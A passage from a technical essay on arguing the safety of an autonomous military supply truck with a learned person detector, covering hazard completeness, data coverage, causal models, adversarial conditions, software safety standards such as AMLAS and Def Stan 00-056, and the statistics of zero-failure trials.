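The second row contains a hazard that the truck's top claim does not cover. If the truck blocks the only track while an ambulance is behind it, someone may die without any collision.

Hawkins and colleagues record a hazardous scenario as an activity, a state of the environment and a decision. In one example, a truck is following a track, a soldier is lying on the track, and the truck keeps its speed. They leave out the system's belief about the environment, since a wrong belief is only one possible cause of the decision. The scenario therefore still applies if the developers replace the truck's detector.

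With two possible states of the path, two beliefs and four options (keep going, slow down, go round, stop), the full table has 16 rows, and anyone can check that none is missing. However, the table covers only the combinations its headings define. No row covers the soldier under the parked truck, because the table was built around whether a person was on the path. To conclude that they have found every hazard, the developers need a side claim that their list of decisions and surroundings is complete.

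In the York template, the safety case claims that developers have identified all hazardous scenarios. The evidence is a report of the analysis and a report of its validation, which might involve an independent review by a qualified and experienced person or further simulations. Yet Hawkins and colleagues write that nobody can specify every scenario in an open environment such as an urban street, because there are too many. The two reports support a weaker claim that is still worth making, which is that competent people searched carefully and other competent people found nothing to add.

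### Why the search has no provable end

Hawkins and colleagues also suggest comparing the scenarios with field data. Developers might then stop searching when the field data contain nothing new. A statistical estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good makes this rule more precise. The probability that the next observation will be of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose observers record 2,000 encounters between soldiers and supply trucks and sort them into types, ten of which occur only once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is then about 10/2,000, or 0.5%. If the fleet has 20 encounters a day, the developers should expect a new type about every ten days.

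Developers can use this measurement to recognize that they have stopped too early, but not to show that they have finished, because a low rate of new types is not zero and the next new type may kill someone. The estimate also depends on how the observers define a type, since the detector may respond differently to two encounters that look alike to them. And it assumes that future encounters will come from the same mixture as past ones, which a new season or a new enemy can change.

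ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without a fault, allows for an incomplete list of hazards. Developers search for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the system, and either redesign the system or restrict its use. They then argue that the remaining unknown triggering conditions are acceptably unlikely. As Burton and McDermid point out, the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for "acceptably", and in complex systems some unknown conditions will inevitably remain. The conditions that are hardest to predict combine the surroundings with the state of the system. Engineers will think of low sun shining into the camera, but they are less likely to think of this happening in the second after an emergency stop, when the planner is choosing a new path.

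Developers can make a provably complete list by classifying harms instead of causes. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Skoglund and colleagues propose adapting the usual hazard analysis to produce a complete set of top-level safety requirements, which they regard as key to the safety of automated driving. A quantitative norm sets a maximum frequency for each class of harm. For example, every collision between the truck and a person happens either below 10 km/h or at 10 km/h and above, so two limits cover all such collisions. Developers can therefore state a complete requirement without foreseeing every cause. They still need evidence that the truck stays within the limits, including in situations they didn't foresee, and this is difficult because it requires measuring very low rates.

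### The gap between intention and specification

Even with a complete list of hazards, the requirements might not express what the designers want. Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, call this the semantic gap, which arises when the normal conditions for completely specifying what a system should do are absent. Burton and McDermid give three causes: the environment is complex and unpredictable, the system and its interactions are too, and decisions pass from a person to a machine that lacks the person's understanding of context. A person asked to drive from York to London fills in thousands of details that nobody mentioned, as McDermid and colleagues observe, but a machine's designers have to supply those details.

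Sometimes engineers can close the gap. One of the examples from Hawkins and colleagues is a requirement that a car keep enough distance to react if the car in front brakes suddenly. "Enough" is vague, but engineers can replace it with a calculation based on speed, braking performance and friction. The truck's stopping distance *d* is similar:

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*μg*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes reach full force, *μ* the coefficient of friction between tyres and ground, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 km/h with a delay of 0.2 seconds, the truck needs about 4.3 metres to stop on firm ground (*μ* = 0.5) and 9 metres on mud (*μ* = 0.2). The requirement now has an exact meaning, and engineers can measure the friction, which is its main assumption.

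"Give way to people on foot" can't be reduced to a formula in the same way. The designers intend the truck to leave extra room for a stretcher party, to go when a sentry waves it on, and to treat a kneeling soldier as someone who may stand up. They could write down these three cases, but they would then think of others. Smith and colleagues, drawing on work by Salay and Czarnecki, note that developers often use machine learning because they can't specify the task. Incomplete requirements are therefore a normal result of using machine learning, and more careful drafting will not remove them.

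A partial specification is a practical response. Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) collected the attributes that most commonly accompany the concept "pedestrian", such as a wheelchair, and derived partial specifications from them, such as "a pedestrian may have a wheelchair". They then added matching pictures to a data set for training a pedestrian detector. Developers who do this can claim that their data include every attribute on a published list, and a reviewer can check the claim by looking for the pictures. However, this method will tend to miss rare attributes, such as a camouflage net over a soldier, and the detector is most likely to miss unusual pedestrians.

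### Covering states and covering concepts

Data cover a domain in the strict sense only if they include every possible input. That is possible for the four levers with their 81 states, but four greyscale pixels have 256⁴ states, or about 4.3 billion. The largest example McCloskey and colleagues give is a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels. It has 256 to the power 786,432 possible states, a number with about 1.9 million digits, so no test programme could cover a noticeable fraction of them.

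Since most of those pictures are meaningless noise, McCloskey and colleagues proposed covering concepts instead of states. They listed what might vary in a meaningful picture:

- Objects: scale, position, number, orientation and occlusion (how much of the object is hidden)
- Lighting: brightness, contrast, colour, saturation and reflections
- Noise: sensor noise and dirt
- Motion: blurring, shearing and jitter
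- Weather: rain, sun and fog
- Background

These 19 concepts are far easier to reason about than pixels. The main benefit of the approach is that it helps developers find gaps in the training data. For example, a developer who tabulates the training pictures by concept may find that none shows a half-hidden person in fog, and can then take some that do.

Exhaustive coverage is still not possible. Even if each of the 19 concepts has only three levels, such as low, medium and high, there are 3¹⁹ combinations, or about 1.2 billion. Developers can instead cover every pair of levels from different concepts, which takes fewer than 30 well-chosen scenes. But those scenes may miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as low sun, a wet lens and a crouching soldier.

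Covering all 1.2 billion combinations would still not show that the list of concepts is complete, or that a detector that succeeds on one picture with a given combination will succeed on others with the same combination. McCloskey and colleagues' example of defaced road signs casts doubt on the second assumption. The signs' size, lighting and weather may all have been ordinary, so the pictures would count as covered, but the system still misread them. Adding "defacement" to the list fixes that example, but somebody had to see the failure before they knew to add the concept, so other concepts may still be missing. McCloskey and colleagues concede that being exhaustive is difficult even within one category, and claim only that developers can demonstrate resilience.

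Developers must also decide which domain the data should cover. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) separates the operational design domain, which is what the designers intended, from the target operating domain, which is where the system is actually deployed. If the truck's developers have thorough data for rain, mud and woodland, but the army sends the truck to a dusty valley, their coverage figures will be correct only for the domain they designed for.

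### Causal models of the operating domain

A list of operating conditions doesn't show which of them cause danger. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains that a model that predicts well may have learned only that poor visibility and collisions tend to occur together. Safety engineers need to know how the risk changes when visibility gets worse and everything else stays the same.

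Suppose the truck's developers count near misses per 100 hours of driving, and find these rates:

| | Clear | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours, with few soldiers about | 1 | 3 |
| Busy hours | 5 | 15 |

Fog triples the rate in both rows. But most of the fog comes at dawn, so 90% of the foggy hours are quiet, compared with 20% of the clear ones. The average rate is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 15 = 4.2 in fog and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2 in clear weather. A developer who looked only at the averages would conclude that fog makes no difference.

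In a causal model, the developers record that the time of day affects both the fog and the number of soldiers about. They can then calculate what would happen if fog came regardless of the time of day:

rate(do(fog)) = Σₜ rate(fog, *t*) P(*t*)

Here "do(fog)" means that fog is imposed rather than just observed, and *t* is either quiet or busy. If 30% of all the truck's hours are quiet, the rate in fog is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 15 = 11.4, compared with 3.8 in clear weather. The developers need the 11.4 figure if the truck moves to a place where fog lasts all day.

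*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes models of this kind that combine causal links with probabilities and explicit safety constraints. Engineers would use the same model to analyse hazards, derive requirements and monitor the system in operation. For the truck, they would derive a minimum visibility requirement from the link from fog to near misses, and the truck would check that the requirement was met while driving. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) similarly uses hazard analysis and fault trees to find which conditions, such as rain, fog and snow, contribute to hazardous events. It includes those conditions when estimating how uncertain a learned component's output is during operation.

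Causal models improve the reasoning about known conditions and make it easier to inspect, because a reviewer can dispute a specific arrow in the diagram. They do much less to show that all hazards have been identified. Zou and colleagues illustrate their method with examples from driving, but these examples don't show that engineers who use it miss fewer hazards. The arrows are also assumptions that data alone often can't settle, since different diagrams may fit the same data. The calculation for fog would be wrong if some unrecorded factor, such as a habit of sending inexperienced units out at dawn, also affected the near misses. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes the general point that better calibration, meaning probabilities that match observed frequencies more closely, cannot reveal a hazard that the model cannot represent.

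### When an adversary chooses the conditions

Unlike weather, an enemy looks for a truck's weaknesses and can change the frequencies that most claims about the operating domain include. In the earlier calculation, the assumptions failed in 1% of the truck's hours, and the truck could just meet its target if it injured someone once per 2,000 of those hours. If an enemy learns that smoke violates the assumptions and uses enough of it to raise that share to 10%, the overall rate becomes one injury per 18,000 hours, more than five times the target, even though the truck hasn't changed.

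The enemy will also prefer the worst conditions to the average ones. In the table of near misses, fog was rare in the busy hours, but an enemy can create smoke at noon. Estimates based on past encounters, including the estimate of how often something new will turn up, have no basis when someone deliberately chooses the next encounter. Even small changes can be enough. Smith and colleagues note that an adversary's alterations to an input can turn a safe output into a hazardous one, and defacing a sign takes only a few minutes.

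*Assured autonomy* (2025) argues that developers should build operational safety through adversarial design instead of filtering a system's outputs afterwards. The article is conceptual and does not test the idea, but it suggests a better form for the claim. Developers can list what an enemy might do, such as laying smoke, dazzling the camera, hanging nets or putting up dummies, and set a limit that the truck must meet under each of these, rather than an average over the conditions it will probably meet. A separate team can then attack the truck by those means. The resulting claim depends on the list and on the attacking team being about as inventive as the enemy, but not on how often the enemy uses each tactic.

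Some attacks also force a trade-off between safety and the truck's mission. A cardboard figure on the track will stop the truck, perhaps where the enemy can fire on it. If the developers then train the detector to ignore motionless figures, it may ignore a wounded soldier lying still.

### Claims that the evidence can support

Developers can still support three narrower claims. One is that named analysts applied a stated method, such as STPA, to a stated version of the design, and that independent reviewers checked the work. Records can establish this, and a reviewer can refute it by finding a command that the analysts skipped. The claim supports the truck's safety only to the extent that the method finds hazards.

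A stronger claim is that the developers have dealt with every hazard on a published list. For each entry, a reviewer can look for a requirement, a design feature and a test result. The list should include the domain it applies to and the date of its last revision, so that a soldier who encounters a new hazard can see that it is missing from the list and report it.

The third claim concerns conditions outside the list. McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system will always stay within its intended domain, so developers need evidence that it recognises when it has left. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the system may recognise the boundary too late, miss it altogether, or switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside". The boundary may also be unclear, as when rain turns to sleet and then to snow. Sensors often can't measure the relevant condition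 directly, so engineers use a substitute and leave a margin. For instance, a car might treat the rain as too heavy when its automatic wipers switch to their fast setting, provided this happens before the rain reaches the true limit.

Assessors can measure how often the truck recognises that it has left its domain, but they cannot measure completeness in this way. If they stage 299 departures, chosen at random from stated kinds such as thick fog, deep water and snow, and the truck recognises all of them in time, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of departures of those kinds. Recognition makes the overall target much easier to meet. Suppose the truck spends 1% of its hours outside its domain, stops safely whenever it recognises this, and fails to recognise it in 1% of those hours. It then spends only 0.01% of its hours outside the domain without recognising it. During those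 hours it can injure someone as often as once per 20 hours and still meet its target, whereas without any recognition the limit was once per 2,000 hours outside the domain.

The assessors must measure the share of hours outside the operating domain that the truck misses, as well as the share of departures, because a truck that has not detected fog will keep driving in it. The measured rate also applies only to the kinds of departure that they staged. The truck can detect fog because fog affects its sensor readings, but if an allied unit arrives in uniforms that are new to its detector, every reading may look normal. The truck will then stop for being outside its domain only if somebody has told its operators about the uniforms.

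## Arguments from standards and development process

Once the truck's developers have written their safety requirements, they have to show that the truck meets them. Engineers often argue this from the way they built the system. The argument has two premises:

1. The developers built the truck's software as standard S requires.
2. Systems built as standard S requires have been safe.

Developers may argue that an autonomous truck is safe because its software complies with a safety standard. Software safety standards consist mostly of activities that developers must carry out, such as reviewing requirements and measuring how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Compliance is therefore evidence about the developers' work, but the conclusion is about how the truck behaves.

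### Which premise carries the weight

Auditors can check the first premise by comparing the project's records with the standard, and one missing review would refute it. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, for which there is little evidence. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, report on a 2014 workshop where researchers, companies and regulators discussed how to assess standards for safety-critical software. They conclude that little is known about whether such standards work, or even what "work" means. In their view, relying on a standard is an experiment, and it is unplanned if nobody collects data on the results.

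The usual evidence is that industries with strict standards, such as aviation, have good safety records. Graydon and Holloway find this unconvincing. Careful developers may both follow standards and build safe software, and several people at the workshop thought that the best teams would keep building safe software without the standards. Nobody has measured the correlation either, and it is hard to measure because accidents are rare, standards change between editions, and some assessors are more lenient than others. To show with 95% confidence that software fails less than once per billion hours, assessors would need about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to log them. Even a proven correlation might not extend to the truck, because a standard that worked for earlier systems may work less well for more complex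 or more autonomous ones.

Suppose 99% of teams whose trucks meet the safety target pass the conformance audit, but so do 90% of teams whose trucks do not. Passing the audit then scores only 0.05 on the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure of evidential support, so it is very weak evidence that a team's trucks meet the target. The score would be much higher if teams with unsafe trucks usually failed the audit, but nobody knows how often they do.

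People at the workshop suggested that "work" might mean limiting the uncertainty in a claim about the software, making particular mistakes less likely, keeping incompetent developers out of the industry, or giving certifiers a way to force improvements. All of these are good reasons to have standards, but only the first directly supports the truck's top claim. Preventing known mistakes helps only to the extent that the truck resembles earlier systems. Graydon and Holloway give the example of a rule against most backward jumps in a program, which may have prevented errors in assembly language but does not apply to most software in higher-level languages.

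Many standards also address correctness, meaning that the software meets its requirements, and leave safety to a separate analysis. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, works this way. If the truck's requirements do not cover soldiers sheltering under it, the truck can run one over even if its developers followed such a standard perfectly.

### Integrity levels and written code

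Standards use integrity levels to require more rigorous development where failure would be more dangerous. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four. Developers need more evidence at each higher level (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025, *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*). The table gives the target failure rates for functions in frequent or continuous use, and the test coverage that the standard most strongly recommends for software.

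| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | What the tests should exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Every entry point to the code |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Every statement |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Every branch |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Every condition that affects a decision |

The truck's target of fewer than 10⁻⁵ harmful collisions per hour is comparable to level 1, although the levels apply to individual safety functions, such as emergency braking, not to whole vehicles.

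Engineers can estimate a relay's failure rate from the records of similar relays. Software does not wear out, so the standard prescribes development techniques for each level, on the assumption that more rigorous techniques produce software that fails less often. Engineers do not calculate a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ from full branch coverage. The table therefore contains the second premise of the conformance argument in numerical form.

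The techniques suit written code such as the truck's braking monitor. Developers trace each requirement to the lines that implement it, and each line back to a requirement, so a line with no purpose stands out. Reviewers read the code, and structural coverage measures how much of it the tests have exercised. Suppose one rule applies the brakes if the truck is moving and an object is inside the stopping distance, or if the sensor reports a fault. Three conditions have eight combinations, but the strictest kind of coverage requires only tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself, so four tests are enough. With no fault, the monitor should brake when the truck is moving and an object is close, and should not brake in the two tests where only one of these is true. In the fourth test, it should brake when the sensor reports a fault with no object close. If tests written from the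 requirements leave part of the code unused, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something that nobody asked for.

Structural coverage reveals almost nothing about the person detector. The program that runs a neural network consists largely of loops that multiply numbers, add them up and replace negative results with zero. One picture can be enough to exercise every statement and branch, even if the network's parameters are random. The detector's behaviour depends on millions of those parameters, which count as data, not code. Reviewers cannot learn from reading the loops whether the detector recognises a kneeling soldier.

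### The principles behind the Dstl study

The consortium in the Dstl study based its argument on five principles of software safety, called "4+1" because the fifth governs how much confidence developers need in the other four. McCloskey and colleagues explain what goes wrong with each when the software is learned.

The first principle is that developers define safety requirements for every way the software might contribute to a hazard. They can't do this fully if they can't foresee every scenario, so McCloskey and colleagues suggest partial specifications.

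According to the second, the detailed design must preserve the intent of those requirements. For the braking monitor, developers can divide "stop in time" into a sensor delay, a distance calculation and a brake command, and check each part. A learned component has no such hierarchy, because its developers work partly by trial and error and their decisions affect one another. If they shrink the camera pictures to make the detector faster, distant soldiers may become too small to recognise, and the developers may then need a different network or different training data. McCloskey and colleagues therefore want developers to justify every design step in a way that accounts for these dependencies.

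The third principle is that the software satisfies its requirements. For hand-written code, developers can support this with both analysis and testing. A learned network is hard to interpret, which limits or rules out analysis, and testing alone cannot prove that the network meets its requirements.

Under the fourth, developers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour in the software, including behaviour introduced by their own design decisions or mistakes. In a learned component, such behaviour can come from the choice of data, learning algorithm, model or evaluation criteria. For instance, developers who keep the version of the detector with the best average recall may discard one that was better at finding people lying down. Allsopp and colleagues made the search for such errors more systematic by representing development as a series of artefacts, such as data sets and models, and the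 steps that turn one into the next. They used this representation to identify where hazardous errors could enter.

The last principle, "+1", is that confidence should match the software's contribution to risk. Integrity levels serve this purpose for written code. McCloskey and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no such levels existed for learned software, so developers would have to argue case by case that confidence was sufficient until experts agreed on good practice.

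The consortium turned the principles into nine argument templates, McCloskey and colleagues reported, each supporting one claim:

1. The system is safe.
2. The developers have identified the system-level hazards.
3. They have managed the learned software's contribution to those hazards.
4. They have identified the safety requirements for each "concern", which seems to mean an aspect of the development, such as the data.
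5. They have managed the hazards that development introduces.
6. They have satisfied the safety requirements for each concern.
7. The tests are sufficient.
8. The analyses are sufficient.
9. The reviews are sufficient.

Most of the evidence supports the claims about tests, analyses and reviews. The argument for the monitor can draw on all three, since analysts can calculate its worst-case delay and reviewers can read its rules. The argument for the detector has to rely mostly on tests, and the template does not determine how many are sufficient.

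### AMLAS, a process for learned components

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage process that researchers at the University of York designed specifically for learned components. Developers complete part of the safety argument at each stage.

1. Scoping: the developers list the safety requirements that the wider system's safety analysis has allocated to the component. One example is that an object detector 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions. The requirement may be less demanding if another part, such as the truck's braking monitor, provides a backup.
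2. Requirements: they translate each allocated requirement into terms that apply to a model. The pedestrian example becomes a rule that any box the detector draws may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian.
3. Data: they specify what the data must contain, collect separate sets for development, testing and verification, and check the sets against the specification.
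4. Learning: they train a model, test it, and justify the way they built it.
5. Verification: they check the model on inputs that were not in its training data. If it fails at dusk, they may have to collect more pictures or revise the requirements.
6. Deployment: they install the model in the system and test whether it still meets the allocated requirements with the real camera and computer.

The second stage is easy to get wrong. A detector that drew no boxes would comply with the box-size rule, so the developers also need a limit on the number of people it misses. AMLAS therefore includes a step in which they validate the translated requirements against the original ones.

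The top claim of an AMLAS argument is that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. AMLAS records the correctness of those requirements as an assumption, which the safety case for the whole system has to support. Suppose the developers show convincingly that the truck's detector meets its requirement to find people in front of the truck. If nobody allocated a requirement for reversing, the AMLAS claim remains true even when the truck backs into someone.

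Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues argue in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025) that established methods for traditional software do not apply to learned components, because data sets replace the detailed specification. Their method focuses on components that learn from labelled examples before delivery, not on generative models such as large language models. The truck's detector falls within this focus, but a robot controller such as GR00T N1.7 does not.

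Paterson and colleagues report uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. These uses show that developers can follow the process, but not that components developed with it fail less often, so Graydon and Holloway's question about older standards applies to AMLAS too. AMLAS also takes the acceptable level of risk as an input. Developers can use it to organise the evidence that a component achieves 98% recall, but they need the wider safety analysis to determine whether 98% is enough.

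### Grading learned software

Barker and colleagues write that AMLAS is not yet tailored to the highest integrity levels. They use IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that extends IEC 61508 to AI but is not a formal standard. It classifies AI technology by its role and by how well existing methods can assure it. The most demanding role, A1, is for AI that can make decisions automatically in a safety-related system. Class 1 technology, such as a fixed set of expert rules, can fully meet existing standards. Class 2 technology needs additional methods, and Barker and colleagues place learned perception in this class. Class 3 is for technology for which nobody has identified adequate methods.

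The truck's detector would probably be a class 2 component in role A1. That classification means its developers need extra evidence, but it is not an integrity level, because no experience connects a class or role to a failure rate.

In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues conclude that equipment authorities in the Royal Navy cannot assess learned systems with the usual certification by integrity level. The navy now assures machines and their operators separately, much as Britain tests cars and licenses drivers. An autonomous system combines both roles, but the people who certify equipment do not normally judge decisions, and those who train operators do not normally examine training data. Spayne and colleagues propose a third form of assurance to establish whether a system can "operate itself safely", and they expect some systems will never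 qualify.

### What defence rules require

In Britain, the main rules for contractors are in the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-056, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*. Issue 8 of Part 1 dates from October 2023, and a standards retailer still listed it as current in January 2026.

Contractors may use civil standards, but they have to show that each one is appropriate for the contract, identify where it differs from 00-056, and make up any shortfall. The Ministry of Defence expects compliance with standards to form part of the safety case. According to a note, compliance may sometimes be enough to meet the safety requirements if the ministry agrees. This exception would suit the supply truck poorly, because no established standard covers its most dangerous decisions.

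The standard also covers learned software. Contractors must normally trace each safety requirement to its source and record evidence that they have met it. Where machine learning makes it impossible to trace requirements into the software, they must provide "alternative arguments" that the system implements them. The standard does not specify those arguments, so a contractor who cites it must still find a sound one.

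A second document, JSP 936, applies to all defence projects that include AI. Version 1.1 of its compulsory part, published in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), distinguishes what projects "must" do from what they "should" do. But the cover note describes the compulsory part as an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Projects that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. Following JSP 936 could therefore mean meeting the requirements or having a plan to meet them, and a safety case should make clear which applies to the truck's project.

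Military aviation has more specific guidance. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) requires developers to assure a system built with AI to the required level, as with any other way of developing a system. It points them to AMLAS, among other guidance, but says it cannot yet prescribe a solution for learned software unless the design of the wider system limits the risk. It recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training, and suggests safety monitors developed by traditional methods, both of which the truck has.

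The closest American equivalent of 00-056 is MIL-STD-882E, a 2012 standard that the Department of Defense amended in 2023. It grades software by the severity of the accidents it could cause and by how much control it has. If software has autonomous control over hardware that could kill someone, developers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. They could do all of this for the truck's planner, but analysing the detector's code would cover only its loops and not its parameters. The grade can fall if redundant, independent safety mechanisms could prevent the accident, and developers then no longer have to analyse the code. The department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also requires rigorous verification and realistic testing, and includes rules on human judgement, but it excludes unarmed vehicles such as the truck.

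BSI's *BS EN IEC 63187-1 Systems engineering* (2025) is a draft of the first part of an international standard for complex defence systems. According to Barker and colleagues, the standard will extend IEC 61508 to defence but will not address AI directly.

### Standards for cars and aircraft

The car industry has gone further with ISO/PAS 8800, a December 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 21448 and its complement, ISO 26262, which covers hazards from faults in a car's electronics. ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety requirements for AI, data, verification and monitoring after release, and it calls for an argument that the AI is acceptably safe. Developers who conform to it still have to show that their evidence is strong enough to support that argument.

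Aviation has been slower. Two committees, EUROCAE WG-114 in Europe and SAE G-34 in the United States, are jointly writing a process standard for developing and certifying aviation products that use AI. In October 2025, the Military Aviation Authority described it as still in development. The industry has decades of practice with DO-178C in deciding what counts as a satisfactory review or an adequate set of tests, but a new standard for learned software will start without that experience.

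### Choosing an unsuitable standard

With so many standards available, developers may conform to one that barely applies to their system. In *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019), excerpted from their symposium paper, Koopman, Kane and Black warn that a standard's domain, scope and level of integrity must suit the system. For example, passenger cars sold in the United States must comply with federal safety standards, but these deal mainly with mechanical and electrical matters, so compliance is not enough for a safety case that has to cover software.

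The truck's developers could make a similar mistake if they started with a civilian truck whose brakes and steering conform to ISO 26262. The analysis behind that conformance assumed paved roads and, for some faults, a competent driver to handle them, so the certificate would not cover the truck's new use.

According to Koopman, Kane and Black, some car makers have relied on internal software safety guidelines that outsiders cannot examine and that often fall short of accepted practice. A company can answer this objection by comparing its guidelines, clause by clause, with a public standard. Naming a well-regarded technique is not enough. Koopman, Kane and Black give the example of AUTOSAR, a common software framework for cars, and conclude that its use has essentially no power to predict whether a system is safe.

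### Process evidence as backing

Defenders of standards can accept these criticisms and reply that process evidence was only ever meant to support other evidence. The Military Aviation Authority takes a similar position. It considers testing an AI system in all foreseeable operating conditions infeasible, and it does not accept testing as a substitute for assurance of the development process. But where developers cannot comply because no suitable standard exists, it still expects evidence from trials, tests and analysis, along with monitoring in service for signs that the system is unsafe.

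This is a good reply, because interpreting a test result requires facts that the result does not contain. Suppose the truck's detector finds 98% of the people in 10,000 test pictures. Assessors need to know that the army will receive the same version, that the labels are right, and that the developers did not train the detector on the test pictures. Project records can support these claims, and an auditor can refute them. If the auditor finds that 4,000 of the test pictures are video frames adjacent to ones in the training set, the detector may have scored well on them partly because it was trained on almost the same scenes. The 98% then no longer shows how well the detector finds people in new scenes, and the developers have to recalculate it from the other 6,000 pictures.

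## Arguments from tests, trials and simulation

Even if an auditor confirms that the army will receive the truck that the assessors tested, the test results still have to support a claim about safety. Trials are the most direct evidence for such a claim because they measure what the truck does, whereas project records show how carefully its developers worked. The main drawback of trials is the amount of driving they require, which assessors can calculate before the trials begin.

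### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a truck has harmful collisions at a constant rate of *r* per hour, and what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The probability that it drives for *t* hours without a harmful collision is

P(no collision in *t* hours) = *e*⁻ʳᵗ.

When *rt* = 3, the probability of no collisions in *t* hours is about 5%. A truck whose collision rate is *r* or higher therefore has at most a 5% chance of completing 3/*r* hours without a collision. If a truck does so, assessors can claim with 95% confidence that its rate is below *r*.

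For the truck's target of one harmful collision per 100,000 hours, the rule requires 300,000 hours of driving. Twenty trucks, each driving 2,000 hours a year, would take 7.5 years. A target of one per 1,000 hours requires 3,000 hours, which the same trucks could drive in four weeks.

Raising the confidence level requires much less extra testing than lowering the claimed failure rate. For 99% confidence the multiplier is 4.6 instead of 3, so the truck would need 460,000 hours. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the same figure and also covers systems that act only when called on. To show with 99% confidence that such a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, engineers need about 46,000 demands in a row without a failure. Engineers ran a test of this size on the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

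A truck that meets the safety target can still fail the trial. If its true rate of harmful collisions is half the target, it has only a 22% chance of driving 300,000 hours without one. If its rate is a tenth of the target, the chance is still only 74%. To have a good chance of passing a zero-failure trial, a truck must therefore be much safer than its developers intend to claim.

### What one collision does to the total

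A collision during the trial does not refute the claim, but it increases the driving required. With one collision, assessors need the value of *rt* for which a truck at the limit has a 5% chance of having no more than one:

*e*⁻ʳᵗ(1 + *rt*) = 0.05.

The solution is *rt* = 4.74. The table continues the calculation for a target of one harmful collision per 100,000 hours.

| Harmful collisions in the trial | Hours needed for 95% confidence | Years for 20 trucks |
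|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 15.7 |
| 3 | 775,000 | 19.4 |

Assessors should decide before the trial how many collisions they will allow. If they plan for none and extend the trial only when one happens, the probability that a truck exactly at the limit will pass rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Allowing one collision from the start keeps that probability at 5%, and it raises the probability that a truck ten times safer than the limit will pass from 74% to 92%.

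*Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) and other excerpts from the same symposium paper apply this formula to deaths on American roads. Human drivers had about one fatal accident per 85 million miles in 2016. To show that a self-driving car does at least as well, its developers need 255 million miles without a death, 403 million with one, or 535 million with two. Large commercial fleets may reach such totals. *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles had driven 56.7 million miles by January 2025. An army testing twenty trucks can't drive nearly that far.

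### Very low rates, and extrapolating from repairs

No fleet is large enough to demonstrate the most demanding targets through testing. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, it would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing a single unit should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 units they would wait 114 years. To claim the rate with 95% confidence, they would need to test for three times as long without any failures.

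Reliability growth models can require too much testing to support claims of very low failure rates. Engineers test a program until it fails, repair the fault and test again, then fit a curve to the improvement and extrapolate it to the current version. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Their target, at ten inputs per second, was fewer than 3 failures per 10¹⁵ inputs. The curve reached that level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

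Littlewood explains that progress slows down because tests tend to reveal the most frequent faults first, so each remaining fault is harder to find and removing it improves reliability less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and one cannot tell from the earlier trend whether the latest repair did. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the testing since the last repair.

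Koopman, Kane and Black argue against ignoring a collision because its cause has been fixed, since by that reasoning no number of failures would ever count against a system. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reject safety claims that extrapolate from how often human drivers have to take over from self-driving cars, though they consider such extrapolations useful for planning.

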